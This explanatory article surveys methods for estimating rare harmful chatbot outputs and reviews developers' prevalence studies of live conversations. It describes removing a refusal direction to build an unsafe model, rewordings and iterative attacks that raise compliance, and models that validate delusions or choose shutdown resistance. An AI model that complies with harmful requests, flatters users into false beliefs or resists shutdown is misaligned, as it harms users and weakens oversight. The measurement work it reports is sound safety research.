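Llama-3.1-8B complied with five requests in the first test and complied at least once with about 232 in the second. It gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few answers, but to more requests after about 1,000 answers each. A request counts once whether it draws one harmful answer or 5,000, so this doesn't prove that Llama would do more harm. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer half the time on ten requests, and another does so once in 1,000 times on 200 requests. After 10,000 answers per request, the second model will have given harmful answers to about 20 times as many requests. But if people send all the requests equally often, the first model produces 25 times as many harmful answers.

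The grading model may also have inflated the right-hand column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9%, so if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the grader wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of its harmless answers. The grader may have erred more often on other models, whose refusals read differently. Checking a sample of the flagged answers by hand would show how much of the 74.0% is real.

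### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and nearly all of them are harmless. Importance sampling gets more information from each answer by drawing from a model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model.
2. Draw k answers from the unsafe version and have a grader mark each one as harmful (1) or harmless (0).
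3. Multiply each mark by a weight, which is the probability that the original model gives that exact answer divided by the probability that the unsafe version gives it.
4. Average the k results.

The estimate is (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x), where h(x) is the mark for answer x, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe version's probability of giving it.

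Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The original model gives a harmful one once in 10,000 times:

| Answer | Original model | Unsafe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Blunt harmful answer | 0.002% | 19% | 0.000105 |
| Hedged harmful answer | 0.008% | 1% | 0.008 |

Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 400 are refusals, 95 are blunt and five are hedged. The refusals count as zero. The blunt answers add 95 × 0.000105, or 0.01, and the hedged ones add 5 × 0.008, or 0.04. Dividing the total of 0.05 by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

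The estimate's standard error is about 36% of the true value, and direct sampling would need about 79,000 answers to match it. Most of that error comes from the hedged answers, since there are only about five and each carries a large weight. An unsafe version that almost never hedges would give a much worse estimate. If it gave the hedged answer once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 would usually contain none, and the estimate would be 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. The sample would show no sign of the problem, because it would contain plenty of harmful answers, all with similar weights.

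Angell and colleagues made the unsafe version by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction. Removing too much of it produces answers the original model would almost never give, which makes the estimate less reliable. They could also keep the answers closer to the original's by mixing the two models' probabilities for each word or by letting the original finish an answer the unsafe version had begun. They chose the combination of settings they predicted would give the least variable estimates.

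With 1,000 answers per request, the results mostly agreed with direct estimates based on 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reduction is smaller than in the toy example, where the three answers and their probabilities are known, because real answers are long and nearly all unique, and their weights vary much more.

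The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct answers included nothing harmful, so it provides little evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are much lower, including one of about five in a trillion. They may be right, but no one has checked them by direct sampling.

The same method worked for harmful agreement and for hallucination, in which a model invents facts. For each behaviour, the team tested two models on 20 harmless but leading questions, and a larger language model judged the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for harmful agreement, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions.

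These tests don't show how common harmful agreement is. The team chose leading questions because the probability of harmful agreement on an ordinary prompt would have been too low to check. The judge also counted some fairly innocent answers, such as one telling a critic of nine-to-five work that many people share this opinion.

Small changes in wording can matter more than any of these sampling errors. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or adding tricks. Rewording one request raised the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would comply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. They then drew 100 answers directly for each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the riskiest rewordings. The shares were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

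The comparison uses the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording changes the risk less. But the worst wording can account for most of the average risk. If people used 25 wordings equally often, and one had a 28% chance of a harmful answer while the others had almost none, about one person in 90 would get a harmful answer. A test that used one of the other 24 wordings would make the request look practically safe.

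### Forecasting the worst query

A developer also needs to estimate the risk from prompts it hasn't tested. If a share F of test queries have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is 1 − F^n. For example, if one test query in 1,000 is above the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will be too.

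Angell and colleagues tried this formula on their reworded requests, using 30% as the test and 70% as unseen queries, and the predictions were close. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most unseen queries were similar to ones in the test. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the test contained. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted chance that any new query will exceed it is zero, even among a billion.

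Jones and colleagues extrapolate beyond the worst test query. Their main target is worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n queries. They forecast it as Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
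4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability.

The conversion in the second step maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so extending the line can never produce a probability above 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume this shape, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

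If the assumption holds, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion every time n grows tenfold. With logarithms to base 10, this quantity is roughly the number of zeros in "one in a million". Suppose that one test query in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (six zeros) and one in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000 (four zeros). The number of zeros falls by a third with each tenfold increase. The right-hand column shows what happens if the top test query had instead been about a third as risky:

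| Number of queries | Worst-query risk | Worst-query risk with a luckier test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 79 |

A threefold difference in one measurement produces a fivefold difference in the forecasts. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

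The same line gives the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. In the middle column, Q(100,000) is 1 in 60, so the behaviour frequency at a threshold of 1 in 60 is one query in 100,000. A developer might choose a high threshold, such as 50%, to estimate how many prompts would produce the behaviour routinely.

### How accurate the forecasts were

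To test the method, Jones and colleagues used four Claude models from 2024, two of them without safety training. A chatbot trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to simulate deployment. To save computing time, they usually defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

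Overall, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line. Averaging the published errors over all deployment sizes shows how much a larger test helps:

| Test queries | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
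|---|---|---|
| 100 | factor of 105 | factor of 260 |
| 200 | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| 500 | factor of 43 | factor of 220 |
| 1,000 | factor of 22 | factor of 210 |

These factors are geometric averages, and a few very large errors raise them. If the 72% and the averages describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The absolute errors are small because any one exact sentence is very unlikely. But a developer relying on a single forecast can't know whether it is accurate.

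Jones and colleagues also report a higher figure, 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten, but it covers only forecasts that use 900 test queries to predict the worst of 90,000. Each substance had 100,000 queries, enough for only one such split, so the figure is based on at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of substance and model. In the published error tables, the method also did best at a deployment size of 90,000 for three of the four test sizes. The 72% figure is therefore a better guide to the method's general accuracy.

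Forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically off by a factor of six to seven, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. These forecasts concern a single revealing word instead of the whole sentence. When the team averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the typical error fell to a factor of about 2.5, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test.

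Aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output anywhere in the deployment, was harder to forecast. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries, the typical error was a factor of about 20, compared with 330 for the bell curve. The error grew only slightly as deployments got larger. However, the team simulated the larger deployments by reusing queries from the pool of 100,000, so even the largest could not contain a query worse than the worst in the pool.

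Defining harm as one exact sentence is narrow, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a revealing word. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, compared with a factor of three when assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst. The forecasts were probably closer partly because the highest probabilities were already large and couldn't rise much further. When no test query had a probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

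The method also applies beyond people seeking dangerous information. The team generated about 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a chatbot a job and a personality, then measured how often it chose answers such as resisting a shutdown in multiple-choice questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

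A developer can also use the forecasts to decide how to search for failures. Jones and colleagues compared two models for writing attack queries, one needing less compute per query than the other, under the same total computing budget. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

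### Searching for the rare prompt

Importance sampling on a fixed prompt can't show which prompts are dangerous. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They made each input always produce the same output, then estimated how often random inputs would lead each of three tiny models to produce a particular next word. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Measuring them took more than 4 billion random inputs per model and type of input, while each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

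They tried importance sampling on the inputs, which meant favouring words that pushed the model towards the target word, then reweighting the results to correct for this. They also tried to extrapolate from the model's activations. Their main extrapolation method recorded the activations for many random inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second. About 65,000 records yield more than 4 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target word. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

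Importance sampling was more accurate on average, but it works only if the search finds some inputs that trigger the behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but calculating the chance of that code is easy because all codes are about equally likely. A dangerous behaviour that only an obscure trigger sets off might be similarly hard to find, but extrapolating from activations could in principle still assign it a probability.

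*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest words in the same tiny models. The paper also tested an alternative, multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method starts with a random sample, keeps the cases closest to the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage, so six stages that each keep a tenth give 1 in a million.

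Their version applies splitting to the model's activations. It was the more accurate method on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous capability may prefer that bias. But a developer allocating reviewers across dozens of minor faults would waste effort on false alarms.

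Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often answers run to 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or more, a fault that is costly rather than dangerous to users. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of 1,000 answers exceeded 878 tokens. The team generated variations on the prompts behind those answers, and the longest tenth of the new set exceeded 1,719. Repeating the step raised the cut-off to 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

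The whole process used 3,700 answers, and direct sampling with the same number would have found one or two cases. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, had an estimated rate of 1.3%. These are current commercial systems, unlike the small models in most of this research. But the prompts are sequences of 40 tokens that a random procedure picked, which hardly anyone would type, and Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues do not present the results as rates in live use. They checked the method against direct sampling in only four cases, all with open models, and make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

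### When the assumptions fail

Every forecast assumes that live queries resemble the test queries. Eshra and colleagues found that generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Two recent open models fell into endless repetition in 5.7% and 5.0% of cases with one set of prompts, but in 0.61% and 0.09% with another, a roughly sevenfold difference between the models. A developer that tests with invented prompts therefore can't assume that even the relative failure rates of two models will hold in live use.

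Sampling test queries from recent traffic helps, as long as people keep using the system in the same way. Even then, the test can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 20,000 is in a language in which the safeguards barely work, a test of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. A deployment of 100,000 queries will almost certainly contain some. The line through the ten highest test scores would then describe only the tail of ordinary queries, so the forecast will be too low. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast as live queries arrive, which would reduce this error, but only after the model is in use.

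The published tests of worst-query risk extrapolate from 100 queries to at most 90,000. A forecast from 1,000 test queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic would have to extrapolate by a factor of 2.5 million. If the true tail bends away from the straight line, the error grows with the distance of the extrapolation, and nobody has measured that error at such a scale.

Queries also need to be independent. If the ten highest scores in a test all come from near-copies of one prompt, their probabilities will be almost identical, and a line through them may predict hardly any increase at larger scales. Repetition in live use can make the forecast too high. If 100,000 live queries consist of 1,000 prompts that people send 100 times each, the worst-query risk is the one expected for 1,000 queries. But each of those prompts has 100 chances to produce a harmful answer. A developer should therefore group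 near-copies before fitting the line and count how often people send each one.

The forecasts treat 100,000 queries as 100,000 random tries, so for attackers who learn from each attempt, they are closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Someone who rewords a refused request, keeps the version that came closest to working and tries again may reach the same elicitation probability in a few dozen attempts. Other people can then copy the successful prompt.

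The grader's errors limit all of these methods. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, no prompt will appear to have an elicitation probability much below that, however precise the sampling. The forecast of the worst query is less sensitive to false alarms if the ten highest probabilities are far above the false-alarm rate. A grader that misses subtle harm is a more serious problem for the forecast, since it may leave the riskiest queries out of the top ten. Searching for revealing words, as Jones and colleagues did, can produce both kinds of error, because a model might use such a word in a useless answer or give full instructions without it.

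An outside auditor who can only send messages to a chatbot can't use the importance sampling in Angell and colleagues, which requires the model's weights both to create the unsafe version and to calculate how likely the original is to give each answer. The auditor could instead draw many answers per prompt and fit the line to the results, or use splitting, but each estimate would take more sampling. Testing the product does have the advantage of including the filters and hidden instructions that change what users see. A developer that analyses only the model may be estimating a risk that the product's filters mostly remove, or missing one that its search tools introduce.

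Finally, nearly all of this evidence concerns one message and one reply, and Salmani and Lewis found that safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Angell and colleagues give a formula for importance sampling over several turns but did not test it. The formula multiplies the weights of all the replies and relies on a simulated user to write the messages in between. If a typical harmful reply has a weight of a quarter, ten in a row have a combined weight of about one millionth, while a conversation with slightly different replies could have a weight thousands of times larger. A few conversations would then determine the estimate. The simulated user would also have to react to each reply as real people do for the estimate to be accurate.

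## What developers find in live conversations

Tests and forecasts can only approximate what happens when people use a chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates from real conversations. OpenAI counted users who seemed to be in distress, and Anthropic graded conversations for signs that its chatbot, Claude, could distort people's beliefs or take over their decisions.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

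In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three problems:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

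The numbers of people come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which used the number of weekly users at the time. Adding them up would count some people twice, because a person can show signs of more than one problem. The true total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice the number that 0.15% implies. The mistake probably came from adding the suicide and attachment groups together, which gives 2.4 million.

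The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The 0.05% covers messages with explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts therefore counts towards the message figure but not the user figure. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking is probably above 0.15%, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

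OpenAI uses the same description of psychosis and mania for both users and messages, so dividing one figure by the other makes more sense here. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 25 prompts a week in July 2025. If OpenAI counts only what users write, the two shares work out to three or four flagged messages a week for each flagged user, or between two and six allowing for rounding.

With so few messages per person, small detector errors can greatly change the number of users counted. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count someone, and the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. It would then wrongly count about 0.025% of average users each week, which is more than a third of the 0.07%. For people who send ten times as many messages, the error rate would be about ten times as high.

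A weekly share doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If different people did so each week, it would be about 62 million. A small group in lasting difficulty would need continuing support, while a large group in brief crises would need help at the right moment.

All of these figures count people in difficulty rather than bad responses. They include people who were already unwell and people whom ChatGPT answered well, although Futurism described them as perhaps the clearest insight yet into crises that unfold after a chatbot has repeatedly validated someone's delusions. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 560,000 got a bad answer, because the company published only relative reductions in its failure rates.

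### A year later

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months or a year, but the company does not appear to have published new prevalence figures. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still relied on the old figure of 0.15%, which gave 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent among 900 million weekly users. The same rate would give over 1.5 million among the more than 1 billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in September 2026. That increase comes entirely from the number of users, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rate has risen or fallen.

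In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers, who spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If the share is close to 2% and refers to a typical day, those teenagers account for about a quarter or more of all the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT.

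According to the report, in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Many of these conversations would have ended in that time anyway, so the figure doesn't show that reminders work. OpenAI could test whether they do by withholding the reminder from a random group of eligible conversations and comparing those conversations with the ones that received it.

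OpenAI's other recent figures come from tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These percentages measure how ChatGPT responds in a test, so they can't update the 2025 estimates of how many people are in difficulty.

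### What Anthropic looked for

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the team mostly graded the *potential* for these effects. It used four levels, from none to severe. A mild case of reality distortion might be a failure to correct a mistaken statistic. The upper two levels are more serious:

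| Kind of distortion potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot supports questionable beliefs or fails to challenge misperceptions | The chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information |
| Value judgement | The user regularly asks the chatbot to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot |
| Action | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

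The grades for reality distortion describe the chatbot's behaviour, while those for value judgements and actions mostly describe the user's. A rise in action distortion could therefore mean that Claude had started telling users what to do more often, or that more indecisive people had started using it. Severe reality distortion is a broad category that covers both confirming a delusion and providing made-up information.

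The team also graded four features of the user or the relationship that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence, and treating Claude as an authority. These are not harms in themselves, since people who are bereaved or out of work may count as vulnerable even if Claude helps them a lot.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which users had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the remaining conversations on every scale. A model also grouped descriptions of similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

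### What the grader found

| Finding | Share of conversations | Cases a day at 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability of the user | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Actualised reality distortion | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Actualised action distortion | 0.018% | 18,000 |

A distortion is "actualised" when the conversation contains signs that it took effect, such as a user adopting a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude wrote. Severe value judgement and action distortion potential were each rarer than severe reality distortion, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

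The Wilson interval for severe reality distortion is about 0.072% to 0.081%, and the published interval for actualised action distortion is 0.016% to 0.021%. Grading errors are a bigger concern than sampling error. When checked against human labels, the screen missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of the human grade.

Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that called every conversation mild would be within one level of every human grade except severe. Agreement within one level also doesn't measure how often the pipeline wrongly grades a conversation as severe. If such errors occurred in one conversation in 2,000, they would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues accept that their classifiers make mistakes and say the study should not be read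 as a high-precision estimate.

Grouping the conversations flagged as users treating the chatbot as an authority revealed an error. In the second most common pattern, the user was in charge and made Claude call them by titles such as "Master". The grader had correctly noticed a hierarchy but got its direction wrong. A developer that looked only at the total would have missed this, which is a good reason to read descriptions of flagged cases as well as count them.

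The severity threshold affects which problem a company can truthfully report as its most common. Reality distortion is the most common at the severe level. To describe each kind in detail, the team used about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, 7,900 with value judgement distortion and 13,200 with action distortion. If these are all the cases in the sample, action distortion is nearly twice as common as reality distortion when moderate cases are included.

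Reality distortion most often came from Claude validating what the user already believed, followed by unwarranted precision about things it could not know. Outright fabrication was rare. Users often asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In most of the groups, the distortion grew as the conversation continued, so a test of single replies would miss much of it. Value judgement and action distortion usually stayed at about the same level throughout a conversation, as users repeatedly asked for verdicts or scripts.

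Distortion was also more common when the user seemed more vulnerable, attached, dependent or deferential. This link is plausible, but the same model rated both the user and the distortion from the same transcript. It may have graded Claude's replies more harshly when the user seemed to be in crisis, which would produce some correlation even if Claude treated everyone alike. Using one grader for the user's messages alone and another for the replies would reduce this problem, though the second grader would still need enough context to judge the replies.

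Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actualised distortion a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most of the people who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief expressed no regret. But the estimate could also be too high, because a user who writes "you've opened my eyes" might have already held the belief or might not act on it. The 0.048% is best understood as the share of conversations with visible signs of a changed belief, and the share in which Claude actually changed one could be higher or lower.

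Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't comparable. Severe vulnerability appears in 0.33% of Claude conversations, while 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Anthropic's category is broader and includes crises such as abuse and financial collapse. Anthropic also counts conversations rather than users, so one person in a bad week can appear several times.

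### How coding hides the problem

Software development makes up about 40% of Claude conversations, and fewer than 1% of those have moderate or severe distortion potential of any kind. The share is about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture. An average over all traffic mostly reflects subjects in which few people ask Claude about their beliefs or life decisions.

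The average can even improve while conversations about people's lives get worse. In this example, only the 40% share for software and the starting rate of 8% come from the study. Coding doubles, and the flagged share of relationship conversations rises from 8% to 10%:

| Subject | Conversations before | Flagged before | Conversations after | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40,000 | 200 (0.5%) | 80,000 | 400 (0.5%) |
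| Relationships and lifestyle | 5,000 | 400 (8%) | 5,000 | 500 (10%) |
| Everything else | 55,000 | 550 (1%) | 55,000 | 550 (1%) |
| All conversations | 100,000 | 1,150 (1.15%) | 140,000 | 1,450 (1.04%) |

The overall rate falls by a tenth, even though flagged conversations rise by a quarter and the rate has not fallen in any subject. A developer can avoid misleading readers in this way by publishing the rate and number of conversations for each subject. It could also apply today's rates to last year's mix of subjects, as epidemiologists adjust death rates for age when they compare countries.

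A higher rate in personal conversations doesn't necessarily mean that Claude handles them badly. People ask for relationship advice because they want someone else's opinion, and a user who regularly asks whether they are a good person meets the threshold for a moderate grade. Comparing two models' replies to the same personal questions would show more about the models than comparing conversations about relationships with conversations about coding.

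### The rise in rated conversations

To see whether distortion was becoming more common, Sharma and colleagues applied the same grading to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They used conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability and the other amplifying features also rose. Signs of actualised distortion increased in the summer but fell towards the end of the period. All of these rates stayed below 10%.

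The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025. If the models had been the only cause, the rate should have jumped at their release, but it increased over several months. The new models might still have contributed, for example by attracting different users or encouraging people to discuss more personal matters.

A shift towards riskier subjects explains at most part of the increase. The six subjects with the most distortion became more common among the rated conversations, but distortion also rose within those subjects. People may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Sharma and colleagues think it less likely that users' lives got harder, because they would not expect vulnerability in a whole population to follow such a clear trend.

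The people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with distortion and 600 in which users complain about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, 700 rated conversations remain, and the share with distortion rises from 5% to 7.1% even though the number with distortion is still 50.

The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Replaying the same user messages through the older and newer models would show whether the models' replies had changed. To track future trends, Anthropic could grade a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keep only the totals. That would avoid relying on ratings without storing anyone's chats for longer.

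### Users approve of flagged conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations in general. This was true of all three kinds of distortion, and consistently so across subjects. Conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs were also rated above average. Those with actualised value judgement or action distortion were rated well below average, probably because the grader often identified them by the user's expressions of regret.

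People didn't rate flagged conversations lower than others, as we would expect if they reliably noticed and disliked distortion. This doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled. A rating covers a whole conversation, so someone may approve of a useful answer and overlook a misleading one. We also can't know how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. A developer that monitors satisfaction would count many of these conversations as successes.

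Ratings also matter because developers use human preferences in training. A preference model learns to predict which answers people will like, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. To test whether this encourages distortion, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit it and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then chose among the answers using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

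Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share with distortion. So this preference model did not reward distortion as strongly as the users' ratings might suggest, but it did not discourage it either. The prompts were artificial, and the grader sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training against such a grader could teach a chatbot to add the phrase without changing its advice.

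### Companies that grade themselves

Both companies chose what to count, built the detector and decided what to publish. In Anthropic's study, Claude models also graded conversations with other Claude models. If those models share errors, the grader may miss a bad reply for the same reason the other model wrote it. Human reviewers can detect this only if they check enough severe cases and enough conversations that the grader did not flag.

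The other main complaint is that companies publish a figure once and don't update it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has called for regular data. A single figure shows roughly how large a problem is, but repeated measurements are needed to tell whether an update made it worse. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones.

Companies have reasonable replies to some of this. Conversations about suicide or delusions are among the most sensitive data they hold, and people might stop seeking help if they thought strangers were reading what they wrote. The methods are also new. A company that settled on its definitions too early might spend years tracking the wrong thing, and one that improved its detector might find more cases and be blamed for a worsening problem.

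Privacy justifies withholding transcripts much more than it justifies withholding totals, since Anthropic produced its rates without publishing any raw conversations. Companies can also handle changes in method by relabeling an old sample whenever a definition changes and publishing both results. Anthropic has published its grading instructions, which other companies could apply to their own traffic.

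Companies have little commercial reason to measure and report harm. Platformer points out that OpenAI is trying to reduce emotional dependence in some distressed users while building products that people feel they can't live without. Publishing an unflattering number also puts a company at an immediate disadvantage if its competitors publish nothing, which is the best argument for requiring all of them to report.

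Apart from reviews of live conversations, outsiders have few ways to learn what people tell a chatbot. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Neither her parents nor her therapist had known that she was suicidal, and her family discovered the conversations only months after her death. A count based on conversations could have included her while she was alive, whereas surveys of relatives and doctors would have missed her.

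### Audits of the product itself

Outside researchers can't measure prevalence without access to live conversations, but they can test the product that people use. Many tests instead use a model's API, the interface through which other software sends it requests. The public app may add filters, hidden instructions and age checks, and may run a different model.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, made 420 persistent attempts, in English and French, to obtain harmful content from chatbots through their apps and APIs. ChatGPT produced the content in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. For Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 60 attempts each. Claude refused almost every attempt through the API and was also resistant in its app. Meta's assistant had no public API. Its app produced the content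 in only 5% of attempts because a filter blocked most requests before the model could answer.

An API test can therefore overstate the risk to ordinary users of one product and be about right for another. Steel and colleagues could not tell how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from the model and how much from the app's other protections, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one tested through the API and sometimes a more powerful one. None of these percentages is a rate in live use, since few people push a chatbot so hard for forbidden content.

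Some safeguards exist only in the app. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that includes alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a simulated teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

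The testers also used more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, to discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of those parent accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, which suggested to the institute that alerts depend on an account's history. The testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13.

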